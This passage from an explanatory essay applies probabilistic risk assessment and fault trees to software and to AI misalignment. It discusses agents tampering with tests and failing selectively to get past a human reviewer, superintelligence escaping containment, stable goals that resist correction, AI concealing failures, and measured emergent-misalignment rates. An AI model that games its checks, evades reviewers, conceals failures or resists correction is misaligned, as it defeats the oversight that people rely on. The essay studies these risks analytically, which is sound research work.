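Despite agreement on the principle, the 2013 Brookhaven study found no consensus on how to model digital systems in a PRA, or even on what counts as a software failure. Brookhaven developed two approaches. In the first, experts judge the quality of the development work, and a network of conditional probabilities converts their judgments into a likely number of faults and then into a failure probability. In the second, engineers test the software under the conditions of a particular accident to find the probability of failure in that accident. According to the NRC, a subcommittee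 that heard about the follow-up work was skeptical of the first approach because experts may be biased and the step from faults to failures is difficult.

The Brookhaven analysts also assumed that redundant channels running the same software fail together. The same reasoning applies to two copies of an AI agent with the same training.

Regulators have allowed software into risk analysis without making approval depend on its calculated failure probability. In 2013 the NRC still licensed digital systems by "deterministic" criteria, engineering requirements that a design must meet regardless of that probability. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) later commissioned a review, with workshops in 2022. The consultants told ONR that no single method could estimate software reliability accurately. They found that analysts lacked guidance on how to obtain realistic probabilities and treat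 systematic failures. Without it, analysts tend to assume that one software fault disables every redundant component at once, and their cautious figures can make software artificially dominate the results.

### A channel that may be perfect

In 1997 the US aviation regulator avoided failure probabilities for software and relied on a development standard. That standard's successor requires the most critical software to meet 71 objectives, such as tracing code back to requirements, and software at a much less critical level to meet only 26. The two levels correspond to required failure rates of one per billion hours and one per thousand hours, but Rushby notes that nobody can say how meeting another objective lowers the failure rate. Rushby argues that the extra work makes people more confident that the software has no critical faults, and that this confidence is a subjective probability.

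Littlewood and Rushby call software "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. They apply the idea to a two-channel system like the one at Sizewell B. Channel A is complex and certainly has faults, while channel B is simple enough that it might have none. Either channel can shut the reactor down, so the system fails only if both channels fail.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of the two channels would be a mistake. Experiments, including one by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986, had shown that engineers cannot count on separately developed programs to fail independently. One reason is that some demands are harder than others. Suppose that one demand in ten is hard, and that each channel independently fails on 1% of the hard demands and on none of the easy ones. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000, and multiplying the two probabilities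 gives a joint failure rate of one in a million. But both channels actually fail on 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 of all demands, or one in 100,000, because when channel A fails, the demand is more likely to be hard, and so channel B is more likely to fail too.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by asking whether B is perfect instead of how often it fails. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B is not perfect. The chance that both fail has two parts:

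P(both fail) = P(both fail and B is perfect) + P(both fail and B is not perfect).

The first part is zero, because a perfect channel never fails. The second part cannot exceed P(A fails and B is not perfect), since dropping the requirement that B fails can only make the event more likely. In effect, this assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The rule for an AND gate then gives

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails given that B is not perfect) × pB = pA × pB.

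The last step requires A's failure and B's imperfection to be independent, and they are if pA and pB are known. Once pA is fixed, whether A fails depends only on which demand arrives, and B's imperfection does not vary with the demand. Learning that B has a fault therefore does not change the probability that A fails on the next demand, whereas learning that B has just failed would suggest that the demand is hard. If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

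Littlewood and Rushby also interpret pB as a frequency. They treat B's program as a random pick from all the programs that the same development process might have produced, and pB is the share of those programs that are not perfect. Nobody can draw such a sample, so assessors have to judge pB from other evidence, such as a formal specification that captures the critical properties, a proof that the program satisfies it, and tests without failures.

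A claim that a system is perfect is more useful the longer the system runs. Over a thousand demands, for example, the sealed controller was far less likely than the sticking valve to fail at least once. Rushby suggests using such a claim to justify confidence in aircraft software over the life of a whole fleet, since no amount of testing could directly show a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

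### Uncertainty about both numbers

In reality assessors know neither pA nor pB exactly, and what they believe about one may bear on the other. If B turns out to be imperfect, the cause might be a flaw in the analysis of hazards behind both channels, in which case A is probably worse than they thought. Littlewood and Rushby therefore average pA × pB over the assessor's beliefs about both. Write E for an average over those beliefs. By the definition of covariance,

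E(pA × pB) = E(pA) × E(pB) + Cov(pA, pB).

The covariance is positive if high values of pA tend to go with high values of pB. For example, suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the shared hazard analysis is sound:

| Hazard analysis | Credence | pA | pB | pA × pB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Flawed | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Average | | 0.00109 | 0.059 | 0.000501 |

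Multiplying the averages of pA and pB gives about 0.000064. The correct bound is 0.000501, nearly eight times as high, and the difference of 0.000437 is the covariance. Nearly all of the bound comes from the second row, so the assessor would gain more by rechecking the hazard analysis than by improving either channel.

The AND gate gives the same answer. If the assessor learns that B is imperfect, the credence that the hazard analysis is flawed rises from 10% to 85%, and the expected value of pA rises from about 0.001 to 0.0085. Multiplying 0.0085 by 0.059, the probability that B is imperfect, gives 0.0005. The dependence exists only in the assessor's beliefs about the channels, which have not changed.

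Few assessors could fill in such a table with confidence. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, ask what an assessor can claim without knowing how the two doubts are related. In one example, the assessor is 95% confident that pA is below one in 100,000, and 95% confident that pB is below one in 100. The same mistake might undermine both limits, so there could be a 5% chance that both are wrong. If the assessor cannot say how wrong, the worst case is that pA and pB are then both 1, and the bound averages about 0.05, which is half a million times the product of the two limits.

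If the assessor is also certain that, even in the bad case, pA is below one in 1,000 and pB is below one in 10, the bound falls to one in 100,000 or less. The assessor can also claim at least 90% confidence that the system's failure probability is below one in ten million, because two doubts of 5% add up to at most 10%.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, apply similar arithmetic to a safety claim as a whole. Say that engineers claim a new aircraft has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophe on each flight. Assessors are 99% confident in this, but if it is wrong they would trust only a limit of one in 1,000. The chance of a catastrophe on the next flight is then at most

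0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

which is 10,000 times the engineers' figure. A claim of one in a trillion, held with the same confidence, would hardly change the result. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini give the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly wrong an assessment can be.

### From an imperfect program to a misaligned goal

The closest engineering precedent for treating a misaligned goal as a basic event is pB, because it is a credence about a design. It concerns a fixed feature of one system that does not change randomly between demands. An AND gate multiplies pB by an ordinary failure rate, and Littlewood and Rushby prove that this multiplication is valid under stated conditions. Anyone who objects to a credence in a misaligned goal simply because it is about a design would also have to reject their result.

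For the software agent that might tamper with its tests, the human reviewer is channel A, and "the agent has a misaligned goal" replaces "B is not perfect". If the credence that the agent has such a goal is 0.1 and the reviewer misses one forbidden edit in a hundred, the product is again 0.001. This figure is right only under the conditions given in the proof.

One requirement is that the system does no harm when the leaf is false, meaning the agent has no misaligned goal. Rushby notes that the first term of the sum is zero for perfection but not for other properties. An agent without a misaligned goal can still make a forbidden edit by accident. If it does so on one task in 1,000, and the reviewer misses one in 100 of these edits, the analyst has to add 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 0.000009, where 0.9 is the probability that the agent has no misaligned goal. This term is small here, but it would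 dominate the sum if the credence in the goal were one in 10,000. The analyst can account for it by adding another branch to the tree.

A harder requirement is that pA stays the same whether or not B is perfect. At Sizewell B, the demands came from the reactor, and a fault in one channel could not make the other channel's task harder. Littlewood and Rushby want as little machinery as possible connecting the two channels. A reviewer, however, reads what the agent has written, so an agent that chooses when to fail could raise pA.

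An analyst also needs evidence for a low pB. The engineers at Sizewell B could cite the simplicity of the backup system, whereas a large trained network is closer in complexity to channel A. Littlewood and Povyakalo warn that the result is useless when both channels are too complex for anyone to claim that they might be perfect. An analyst could still set pB at 0.9, but the bound would then be hardly better than relying on the safeguard alone. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect", which relaxes the all-or-nothing condition but still requires very strong evidence about the channel.

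### Accidents in which everything works

Leveson, a leading researcher on software safety, sat on the 1997 committee but did not agree with its conclusion that software probabilities resemble those of other rare events. The National Research Council records no dissent from her on the conclusion that including software failures is better than ignoring them. She argues more broadly that accidents can happen without any component failing, when parts that each work as designed interact dangerously. She wants engineers to look for such hazards by studying how the system is controlled, without assigning probabilities to the hazards.

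Rushby describes an incident that partly fits her argument. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because certain fuel tanks had run low. Two computers managed the fuel, each with a backup. Both were reporting faults, and one could no longer send its output to the rest of the aircraft, but the system rated that one as the healthier and put it in charge. The backups did not take over because that required both computers to report that they had failed. The crew landed at Amsterdam. Some equipment had broken, but the software had followed its rules, which were wrong. Rushby says that flawed requirements were the root cause of every aircraft incident due to software, and that none came from errors in turning the requirements into code.

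Littlewood and Rushby partly answer this. They judge perfection against what the requirements should have been, so a program that correctly implements a bad rule is imperfect, and pB covers it. But an engineer can't work out from a pB of 0.01 which rule is bad. A hazard analysis might identify it, and without one an assessor would have little reason to believe that pB is low. So Leveson's method and theirs are less opposed than they look, although she would not go on to assign a probability.

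Jack Crawford, who had worked on weapons safety in Britain and Australia for 17 years, made a more general attack on PRA in the *Journal of System Safety* in 2001. He described a device whose designers predicted about nine failures in a billion hours of operation. When four were tested, two failed before they had run for an hour in total, in two ways the analysis had not considered. He also cited a British government booklet on 34 failures of control systems, none of which it attributed to random hardware failure. In his view, PRA leads people to assume that systems fail only when their components do, but he had seen a design for an antitank mine that in certain conditions would have killed soldiers laying it by the correct drill.

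Crawford's best-known example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. The estimated chance of success before launch was 98.5%, but the design guaranteed that the rocket would be lost after about 40 seconds, so Crawford concludes that the true probability of success was zero. That would be a mistake if 98.5% was a credence, since a credence can be reasonable even when the fact is already settled. His complaint that the analysis left out the real causes is harder to answer, because even coherent credences about the other leaves don't account for a flaw that no leaf represents.

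Vesely, Fragola and Stamatelatos replied in the same journal (*From Our Readers*, 2002). Vesely was the lead author of the 1981 *Fault Tree Handbook*. They concede that most PRAs do not model what they call functional failures, in which a system runs but does not do what its users need. One of their examples is a booster rocket that fires but lacks the thrust to reach orbit. They regard this as a limit of particular studies, not of the method. Many nuclear PRAs include functional failures, such as a valve that cannot close against the pressure in an accident. In their view, an analyst who relies on assumptions that no longer hold has misused the PRA.

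They also agree with Crawford that a single number without a range is inadequate. Even good analyses are often uncertain by a factor of ten or more where knowledge is lacking. They see the ranking of contributors to risk as one of the main benefits of a PRA, because it is usually more reliable than the total. The 1997 committee had accepted software probabilities for a similar purpose.

A misaligned goal leads to a functional failure in their sense, since the agent runs but does the wrong thing. According to the reply, to model such a failure, analysts have to define how the system should perform, relate its performance to its inputs and conditions, and measure it in tests. For the valve, this means pressures, flows and forces. For the software agent, an analyst could measure how often it tampers with its tests, but a complete model would need a specification of everything its developers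 intend.

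## Unsafe goals in a fault tree of unknown structure, 2016 to 2026

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a fault tree for advanced AI without specifying what its developers should intend. They write about "safe" AI throughout but deliberately take no position on what would qualify. Their model, ASI-PATH, covers artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their scenarios, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. Each version creates a more intelligent successor, a process known as takeoff, until a superintelligence gains "decisive strategic advantage", or enough power to dominate the world, and then causes a global catastrophe such as human extinction.

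### Six conditions for a catastrophe

The top of the tree looks like this:

```
A superintelligence causes a global catastrophe
└─ AND
   ├─ It gains decisive strategic advantage
   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ Superintelligence through takeoff is possible
   │     ├─ Humans create a seed AI
   │     └─ Containment fails
   └─ Its actions are unsafe
      └─ AND
         ├─ Human attempts to make its goals safe fail
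         ├─ The AI does not make its own goals safe
         └─ Nothing deters it from acting unsafely
```

The catastrophe occurs only if all six conditions hold. If each has a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it, the probability of catastrophe is 0.53. If each has a probability of 0.5, it is 0.016.

Researchers disagree about whether takeoff can produce a superintelligence, but the answer is a fixed fact, like the flaw in the sealed controller. The seed AI might have a new design or emulate a whole human brain. Emulation requires three steps to all succeed: scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form and running the simulation.

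Barrett and Baum define containment as any measure that keeps the superintelligence from gaining decisive strategic advantage. They divide it into limits on takeoff and containment of the finished superintelligence. They write that containment fails if either fails, which is an OR gate, but in the next sentence they explain that the AI must both take off and escape containment, which is an AND gate. Their definition favors AND, since a limit that stops takeoff prevents the advantage by itself. If each failure has a probability of 0.3 and the two are independent, the probability that containment fails is 0.51 with an OR gate and 0.09 with an AND gate.

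The other three conditions concern what the superintelligence does with its power. Some researchers have suggested that a sufficiently intelligent mind would become altruistic for game-theoretic reasons, whatever goals its designers gave it. Steve Omohundro disagreed. He argued that even a simple goal such as playing chess well could be unsafe, because the AI might hoard the world's resources to play better. Nick Bostrom argued that nobody could deter a superintelligence that already had a decisive strategic advantage. An analyst who accepts Bostrom's argument would give the last condition a probability of 1 once the superintelligence has that advantage.

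In ASI-PATH, a superintelligence has unsafe goals if human attempts to make them safe fail and the AI does not correct them itself, so an unsafe goal is not a basic event. Someone who thinks a misaligned goal is too vague to be a basic event might prefer this structure, because the analyst has to ask what people did wrong.

### Thirty leaves under one condition

Barrett and Baum further break down the failure of human attempts to make the AI's goals safe, but they warn that this part of the model is exploratory because researchers do not agree on how to make goals safe. They divide the attempts into three kinds. Developers could prove mathematically, before launch, that the goals will be safe or stay stable, or they could steer the goals during takeoff through reward and punishment, somewhat as parents raise a child. The third kind covers any other attempt.

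Each line can fail for any of five reasons:

- Nobody makes an attempt of that kind.
- The theory is wrong. For example, the developers choose a goal that turns out to be unsafe.
- The developers implement a correct theory badly, perhaps through a coding error.
- An adversary interferes, such as a rogue team member or another AI.
- Something else goes wrong.

Each of these can happen before or during takeoff. Three lines, five causes and two timings give 30 leaves.

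Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities to any of them. They considered many of the values highly uncertain, and estimating them rigorously would have taken much more research. They called this an important task for future work and wrote that uncertainty "only means that quantification should proceed carefully". They saw no fundamental difference between analyzing paths to an AI catastrophe and analyzing paths to other technological catastrophes.

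They also thought the tree would be useful without numbers, as a guide to what to monitor and where to intervene. For example, they connected "encourage safety research" to each of the 30 leaves separately, because its effect may differ from leaf to leaf. Persuading developers to attempt a proof before takeoff may be fairly easy, but once takeoff has begun there may be too little time to correct a mistaken theory.

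The layout of the tree strongly affects the result. Suppose an analyst gives every leaf a probability of 0.05 and treats the leaves as independent. Each line has ten leaves under OR gates, so it fails with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or about 0.40. If one successful line is enough to make the goals safe, all three must fail, which has a probability of 0.40³, or about 0.065. If the analyst had not divided each cause into two timings, each line would have five leaves and fail with probability 0.23, and all three would fail with probability 0.012. Splitting the leaves therefore raises the result more than fivefold. A careful analyst would roughly halve a leaf's probability when dividing it in two, but has no failure counts to check the halves against.

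The leaves also depend on what the developers decide. If they rely on training alone, "no attempt" is certain for the other two lines, and the probability of failure is 0.40 instead of 0.065. Developers of current systems are close to this position on proofs. Touzet and colleagues find that the opacity of AI systems hinders strong deterministic guarantees, which a proof would provide.

### A gate that could be AND or OR

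Barrett and Baum also break down the same condition by the safety measures that developers might use. Four kinds of measure go into the seed AI before takeoff: measures that give the eventual superintelligence safe goals, measures that keep its goals stable as it improves itself, measures that keep it open to further training during takeoff, and a catch-all for anything else. Developers can take other measures during takeoff.

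They did not know how to join these measures, so they drew two gates labeled "AND/OR?". Because the tree tracks failures, an AND gate means one working measure is enough, and an OR gate means all the measures have to work. Either gate is plausible for the four built-in measures. An AI that stays open to training may not need safe or stable goals at the start, because people can adjust its goals later. But safe goals may be useless if they change during takeoff.

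They suggest that an analyst could compute the tree with each combination of gates, give each combination a probability, and take the weighted average of the results. Lewis and the other reviewers of the *Reactor Safety Study* accepted the same kind of average in 1978.

Barrett and Baum give no worked example, but one is easy to construct for the four built-in measures. Assume that they fail independently, which is itself in dispute. If each fails with probability 0.3, the AND gate gives 0.3⁴ and the OR gate gives 1 − 0.7⁴:

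| Gate | Each measure fails with probability 0.3 | Each measure fails with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AND (one working measure is enough) | 0.008 | 0.0001 |
| OR (every measure has to work) | 0.760 | 0.344 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.384 | 0.172 |

Changing the gate from AND to OR in the 0.3 column multiplies the result by 94. Making every measure three times as reliable only reduces the average from 0.384 to 0.172. The OR gate contributes 99% of the 0.384, so the average is close to the OR result times the analyst's credence in OR. With leaves at 0.3, an analyst would have to be more than 99.7% confident that the gate is AND to get an average below 0.01.

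The result also depends on the method of averaging. Rasmussen's team used a geometric mean for the control rods. Here it would give 0.078, as if the analyst were about 91% confident in the AND gate.

The other uncertain gate joins the built-in measures to those taken during takeoff. If the takeoff measures also fail with probability 0.3, the four possible structures give 0.002, 0.228, 0.306 and 0.832, which average 0.342. The highest figure is more than 300 times the lowest, even though each leaf's probability is the same in all four trees. Research into which measures are sufficient would therefore be worth more than better estimates of how often each one fails. Barrett and Baum also list the required combination of measures as a key uncertainty.

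### Structures that nobody has listed

A weighted average covers only the structures on the analyst's list, and there are more than two ways to combine the four built-in measures. Barrett and Baum's examples suggest a mixture of AND and OR gates. If openness to training is enough by itself, and safe goals work only when they are also stable, the measures fail when the AI is not open to training and its goals are unsafe or unstable. Without the catch-all, the probability of failure is 0.3 × (1 − 0.7²), or 0.153. Neither a single AND gate nor a single OR gate gives this answer. AND and OR gates can combine four leaves in 166 logically different ways, including those that ignore some leaves, and five leaves in 7,579.

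A defender of PRA can reply that the analyst doesn't need to list all 166 structures. The AND structure gives the lowest probability, 0.008, and the OR structure gives the highest, 0.760. The analyst can report these as bounds without judging how likely each structure is, much as Lewis and the other reviewers recommended reporting bounds where data were scarce.

The bounds are valid only if a working safety measure never makes things worse. Goal stability might, since an AI with stable but unsafe goals would resist later correction. The bounds also apply only to the four leaves in the tree. A fifth safety measure could bring the probability below 0.008 if it were sufficient alone, and a fifth cause of failure could raise it above 0.760.

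An analyst can also give some credence to "none of the listed structures", for example by assigning 0.4 to AND, 0.4 to OR and 0.2 to everything else. The listed structures then contribute 0.307 to the total. Nobody knows what probability the unlisted structures would give, so they contribute between 0 and 0.2, and the total lies between 0.307 and 0.507. This range represents the uncertainty more honestly than the single figure of 0.384, but the 0.2 also needs a justification.

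Nuclear regulators face the same problem on a smaller scale. The NRC's guidance on uncertainty in PRA, NUREG-1855, treats incompleteness separately from uncertainty about parameters and models. When analysts know they have left something out, they can estimate an upper limit for its contribution or show that it is too small to matter. They can also test an important modeling assumption by changing it and recalculating the tree. Neither approach works for a cause that nobody has recognized, which is one reason regulators require safety margins and several layers of defense regardless of the calculated risk.

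### What a number on an "other" node could rest on

Barrett and Baum add catch-all nodes throughout the tree to account for missing causes. Of the 30 leaves below failed goal safety, 14 stand for something that nobody has described. Ten of these belong to unnamed lines of attempt, and four to unnamed causes within the two named lines.

These nodes can determine the result. Suppose that each of the four named causes in a line has a probability of 0.001 and "other failure" has a probability of 0.05. The line then fails with probability 0.054, and eliminating all four named causes would only reduce this to 0.05.

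Kaplan and Garrick could cite years of reactor operation without an unlisted accident as evidence about their "other" category. Nobody has run a superintelligence, so the absence of a catastrophe caused by one does not change an analyst's credence.

An analyst might instead estimate the probability of "other" from how often past failures had unlisted causes. The analyst could fix a list of known causes of failure in current AI systems and count how many of the next hundred failures do not fit it. If ten do not, "other" accounts for about 10% of failures, so if the named causes together have a probability of 0.09, "other" should get about 0.01. This estimate is based on data, but it leaves out failures that nobody noticed, including any that an AI conceals. It also applies to a superintelligence only if the list is about as complete for that system as for current ones, which it would not be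 if the superintelligence failed in ways that much less capable systems cannot.

The node for "other" built-in safety measures poses a different problem, because its probability should depend on the gate above it. If nobody has thought of a further measure, then under an AND gate the missing measure offers no protection, and the node should have a probability of 1. With the three named measures at 0.3, the tree then gives 0.027. Under an OR gate, the node's probability depends on whether another measure is necessary. If it is not, the node should have a probability of 0, and the tree gives 0.657. If it is, failure is certain. The worked example gives the node a probability of 0.3, which none of these cases supports.

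A catch-all node is still better than no node, because it shows the reader that the list is incomplete and lets the analyst test how large the missing part would have to be to change a decision.

### Bands instead of a complete tree

Later work has largely stopped trying to draw one complete tree. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that fault trees can be insufficient because an AI system may actively create new paths to failure. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but they cannot divide a neural network this way. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the assessor's task to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

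Wisakanto and colleagues keep probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) but sample the hazards instead of trying to list them all. Assessors work through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities and knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and which parts of society it could affect. For each entry, they ask what harm would become possible if that feature alone reached its highest plausible level. They must also consider harm from a system that succeeds at something unwanted, which would include a capable AI with a misaligned goal. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that this breadth means less depth, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

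Fault trees remain one tool for tracing a particular harm back to its causes. Assessors break each scenario into steps and estimate the probability of each step given the previous ones. If a red team (testers who try to make the system misbehave) gets past a safety filter in 30% of its attempts, assessors can use that rate as partial evidence when estimating the step in which the system evades its safeguards. They then place the scenario in one of nine likelihood bands. The highest band covers odds between 1:1 and 1:10, and the lowest covers odds of less than one in a trillion. A table combines the likelihood band with one of six severity bands to give a risk level from 0 to 9.

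Bands suit uncertainty about the leaves. The two averages in the worked example, 0.384 and 0.172, both fall in the top band, so assessors need not argue about the difference. But a band that covers a factor of ten cannot contain both gates' results, 0.008 and 0.760, so the assessors would still have to choose a gate. Team members who disagree compare their reasoning and revise their estimates. If they still disagree, the framework uses the highest revised estimate to avoid understating the risk. A team split between the two gates would therefore report the OR result and would not have to justify equal weights.

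The summary for each group of features also reports only the highest risk level among its scenarios. This prevents minor scenarios from diluting a serious one, but it can understate the total risk. If a system has a hundred independent ways to cause the same harm, each with a probability of one in 1,000, the chance that at least one occurs is about 10%, though the highest single likelihood is still one in 1,000. The assessors produce a matrix that counts the scenarios in each combination of bands, so a careful reader could notice the hundred scenarios.

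A scenario that nobody sampled appears in neither the summary nor the matrix. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an "ample buffer" for unforeseen risks, which has the same problem as a number on an "other" node. They acknowledge that estimates for unprecedented events are subjective and hard to validate, and may not be perfectly reproducible. They consider the documentation the main benefit, because others can examine the assumptions behind each estimate.

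### Several models and no outcomes

By 2026 researchers were studying the problem of structure in its own right. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. They write that classical PRA assumes analysts can broadly identify and specify failure modes in advance. This works for well-understood engineered systems, but they consider it a poor fit for AI without significant adaptation, because large language models have opaque decision logic and can fail in ways that hide their errors.

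The experts did not agree on whether to use fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks or something else for a given class of AI risk, but they were closer to agreeing that the field needs several models. Jackson and colleagues suggest that averaging models with different structures may be the most defensible approach, and point to weather forecasting, where analysts weight each model by its past accuracy. Their suggestion extends Barrett and Baum's proposal from single gates to whole models.

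Forecasters can learn those weights because they see an outcome every day. Suppose one model gives a 70% chance of rain on each of ten days, another gives 30%, and it rains on seven of them. An analyst who started with equal credence in the two models should now be about 97% confident in the first. No such record exists for the gates in ASI-PATH because, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, the catastrophes these models describe have not occurred. The weights therefore stay where the analyst first set them, unless research provides some other kind of evidence.

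They suggest that models may still be useful if they rank interventions in the same order, even when their probabilities differ. The four built-in measures show that this can fail. Suppose a developer with measures that each fail with probability 0.3 can afford either to make one of them infallible or to reduce every failure probability to 0.2:

| Plan | Probability of failure under AND | Probability of failure under OR |
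|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.0081 | 0.760 |
| Make one measure infallible | 0 | 0.657 |
| Reduce every failure probability to 0.2 | 0.0016 | 0.590 |

The developer should perfect a single measure if one working measure is enough, and improve all four if they all have to work. By computing both columns, the developer can at least see that the choice depends on the gate, which a single average would not show.

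The workshop also discussed scenarios missing from the models. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover only part of what could go wrong. Such a bound can help identify the main known dangers, but it is much less suitable for showing that a system is safe. The estimate is not a lower bound if an analyst overstates the known risks by more than the missing ones would add, for example by putting too much weight on an OR gate. Touzet and colleagues likewise find that published AI risk scenarios are not comprehensive, since they tend to focus on one domain and usually leave out part of the chain from hazard to harm.

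Some participants at the workshop doubted that complex models were worth building with so little data, because extra detail can make an estimate look more accurate while making it more sensitive to poorly supported assumptions. Jackson and colleagues propose testing parts of a model instead. For example, researchers might measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers and compare the result with the number in the model. Similarly, researchers could test on existing systems whether openness to training makes up for unstable goals. The result would be evidence about the gate, although it might not hold for a superintelligence.

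Touzet and colleagues expect the uncertainty about AI systems to last as long as developers keep building them the current way. They found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations each combine probabilities with deterministic guarantees against outcomes that field considers unacceptable. They recommend the same for AI, along with research into systems that developers can prove safe. A proof could remove much of the uncertainty about a system's behavior, but ASI-PATH would still need a leaf for "theory failure", because developers might correctly prove that an AI will keep a goal that turns out to be unsafe.

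## Whether misalignment is a yes-or-no event, 2021 to 2026

Barrett and Baum's tree classifies a superintelligence's goals as either safe or unsafe. Critics say that misalignment doesn't fit the yes-or-no form that a basic event requires. An AI system can be slightly or badly misaligned, and it can behave well in one setting and badly in another. Further training can remove a bad disposition or bring it back. Critics also say that misalignment, unlike a valve sticking, doesn't happen at a particular time.

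The lack of a specific moment when misalignment occurs is the easiest part of the objection to answer. The flaw in the sealed controller has no such moment either, nor does a software fault. A basic event can describe the state a system is in when somebody relies on it. But the analyst still has to define that state, which is hard because misalignment can be partial, depend on context and change over time.

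### Six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Credence |
|---|---|
| Developers can build powerful AI systems that make plans and understand what they could gain from power over humans | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
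| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith warned that his estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

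The chain works like an AND gate with conditional probabilities, but "the system is misaligned" is not one of its inputs. The third premise comes closest. It compares how hard it is to build aligned and misaligned systems, so it could be true even if developers deployed only aligned ones.

Carlsmith calls behavior misaligned if the designers did not intend it and it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading system that loses money because it misjudges a stock is incompetent, not misaligned. His example of misalignment is a system that should supply electricity to two towns but, in certain storms, sends it to only one because of a flaw in its objectives.

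He then calls a system fully aligned if it would not behave in a misaligned way on any physically possible input, and practically aligned if it does not do so on the inputs it will actually receive. The grid system is not fully aligned, but it is practically aligned if those storms never come.

Both standards turn an uneven disposition into a yes-or-no question, but they give very different answers. Suppose the storms have a 1% chance of occurring each year. The probability that the grid system is practically misaligned is then 1% if it runs for one year and 26% if it runs for thirty, although the system is the same. The probability that it is not fully aligned is 1 in both cases. Carlsmith expects full alignment to be very difficult, at least for power-seeking. An analyst who agrees would assign a probability close to 1 to a "not fully aligned" leaf for almost any powerful system, so the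 leaf would not distinguish dangerous systems from harmless ones.

### At least one system, or any given system

Other researchers later turned the six premises into an interactive model in which users set their own probabilities. Participants in a workshop on the model took the third premise to mean both that alignment is hard enough for at least one powerful system somewhere to be misaligned and that any given deployed system has a reasonable chance of being misaligned. Several wanted to split the premise in two.

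The misalignment of a particular system is a different event from the misalignment of at least one system among many. If developers deploy 50 systems, each with an independent 2% chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

Systems with the same training are not independent. Suppose the 50 systems fall into groups, and that all the systems in a group are misaligned or none are:

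| Groups | Any given system is misaligned | At least one is misaligned | Average number misaligned, if any are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 groups of one | 2% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 10 groups of five | 2% | 18% | 5.5 |
| 5 groups of ten | 2% | 10% | 10.4 |
| 1 group of fifty | 2% | 2% | 50 |

Shared training makes it less likely that any system is misaligned, but the consequences are much worse if one is. The workshop participants noted that aligned systems might help to defend against misaligned ones. About 48 aligned systems would be available to do this in the top row, and none in the bottom row.

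How much real AI systems have in common is an open question. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that shared weights, data and training processes may make the work of AI research agents more correlated than that of human researchers. They write about errors in research, but the same causes could give many agents the same goal.

Reading the table in reverse shows that two people can both give a 40% probability that at least one of the 50 systems is misaligned and still disagree about any given system. Someone who thinks the systems are independent would put the probability for each at about 1%, while someone who thinks they all share one origin would put it at 40%.

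### Misalignment as a rate

Experiments on "emergent misalignment" make it hard to keep treating each system as either misaligned or not. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned a language model (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) to write insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code, but not every time.

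*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives typical rates of misaligned answers for three models, each narrowly fine-tuned on medicine, finance or sports. Each model answered each of 168 prompts from outside its training domain eight times. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

A second measurement in the same work suggests that the change is more widespread than these rates imply. It compares how likely a model is to produce a fixed misaligned answer rather than an aligned one, before and after fine-tuning. For each of the three models, fine-tuning increased the relative likelihood of the misaligned answer in nine of the ten pairs set aside for validation. The training therefore seems to have shifted nearly every choice slightly towards misalignment, but changed the outcome of only some. However,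 ten pairs is a small sample, and the medical model had written the answers.

The rate also varies a lot between models. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports an average emergent misalignment rate of 18.0%, with a standard deviation of 19.0 points, which it attributes to differences between the trained models. A developer who knew only that a model had received this kind of fine-tuning could not confidently predict how often it would misbehave.

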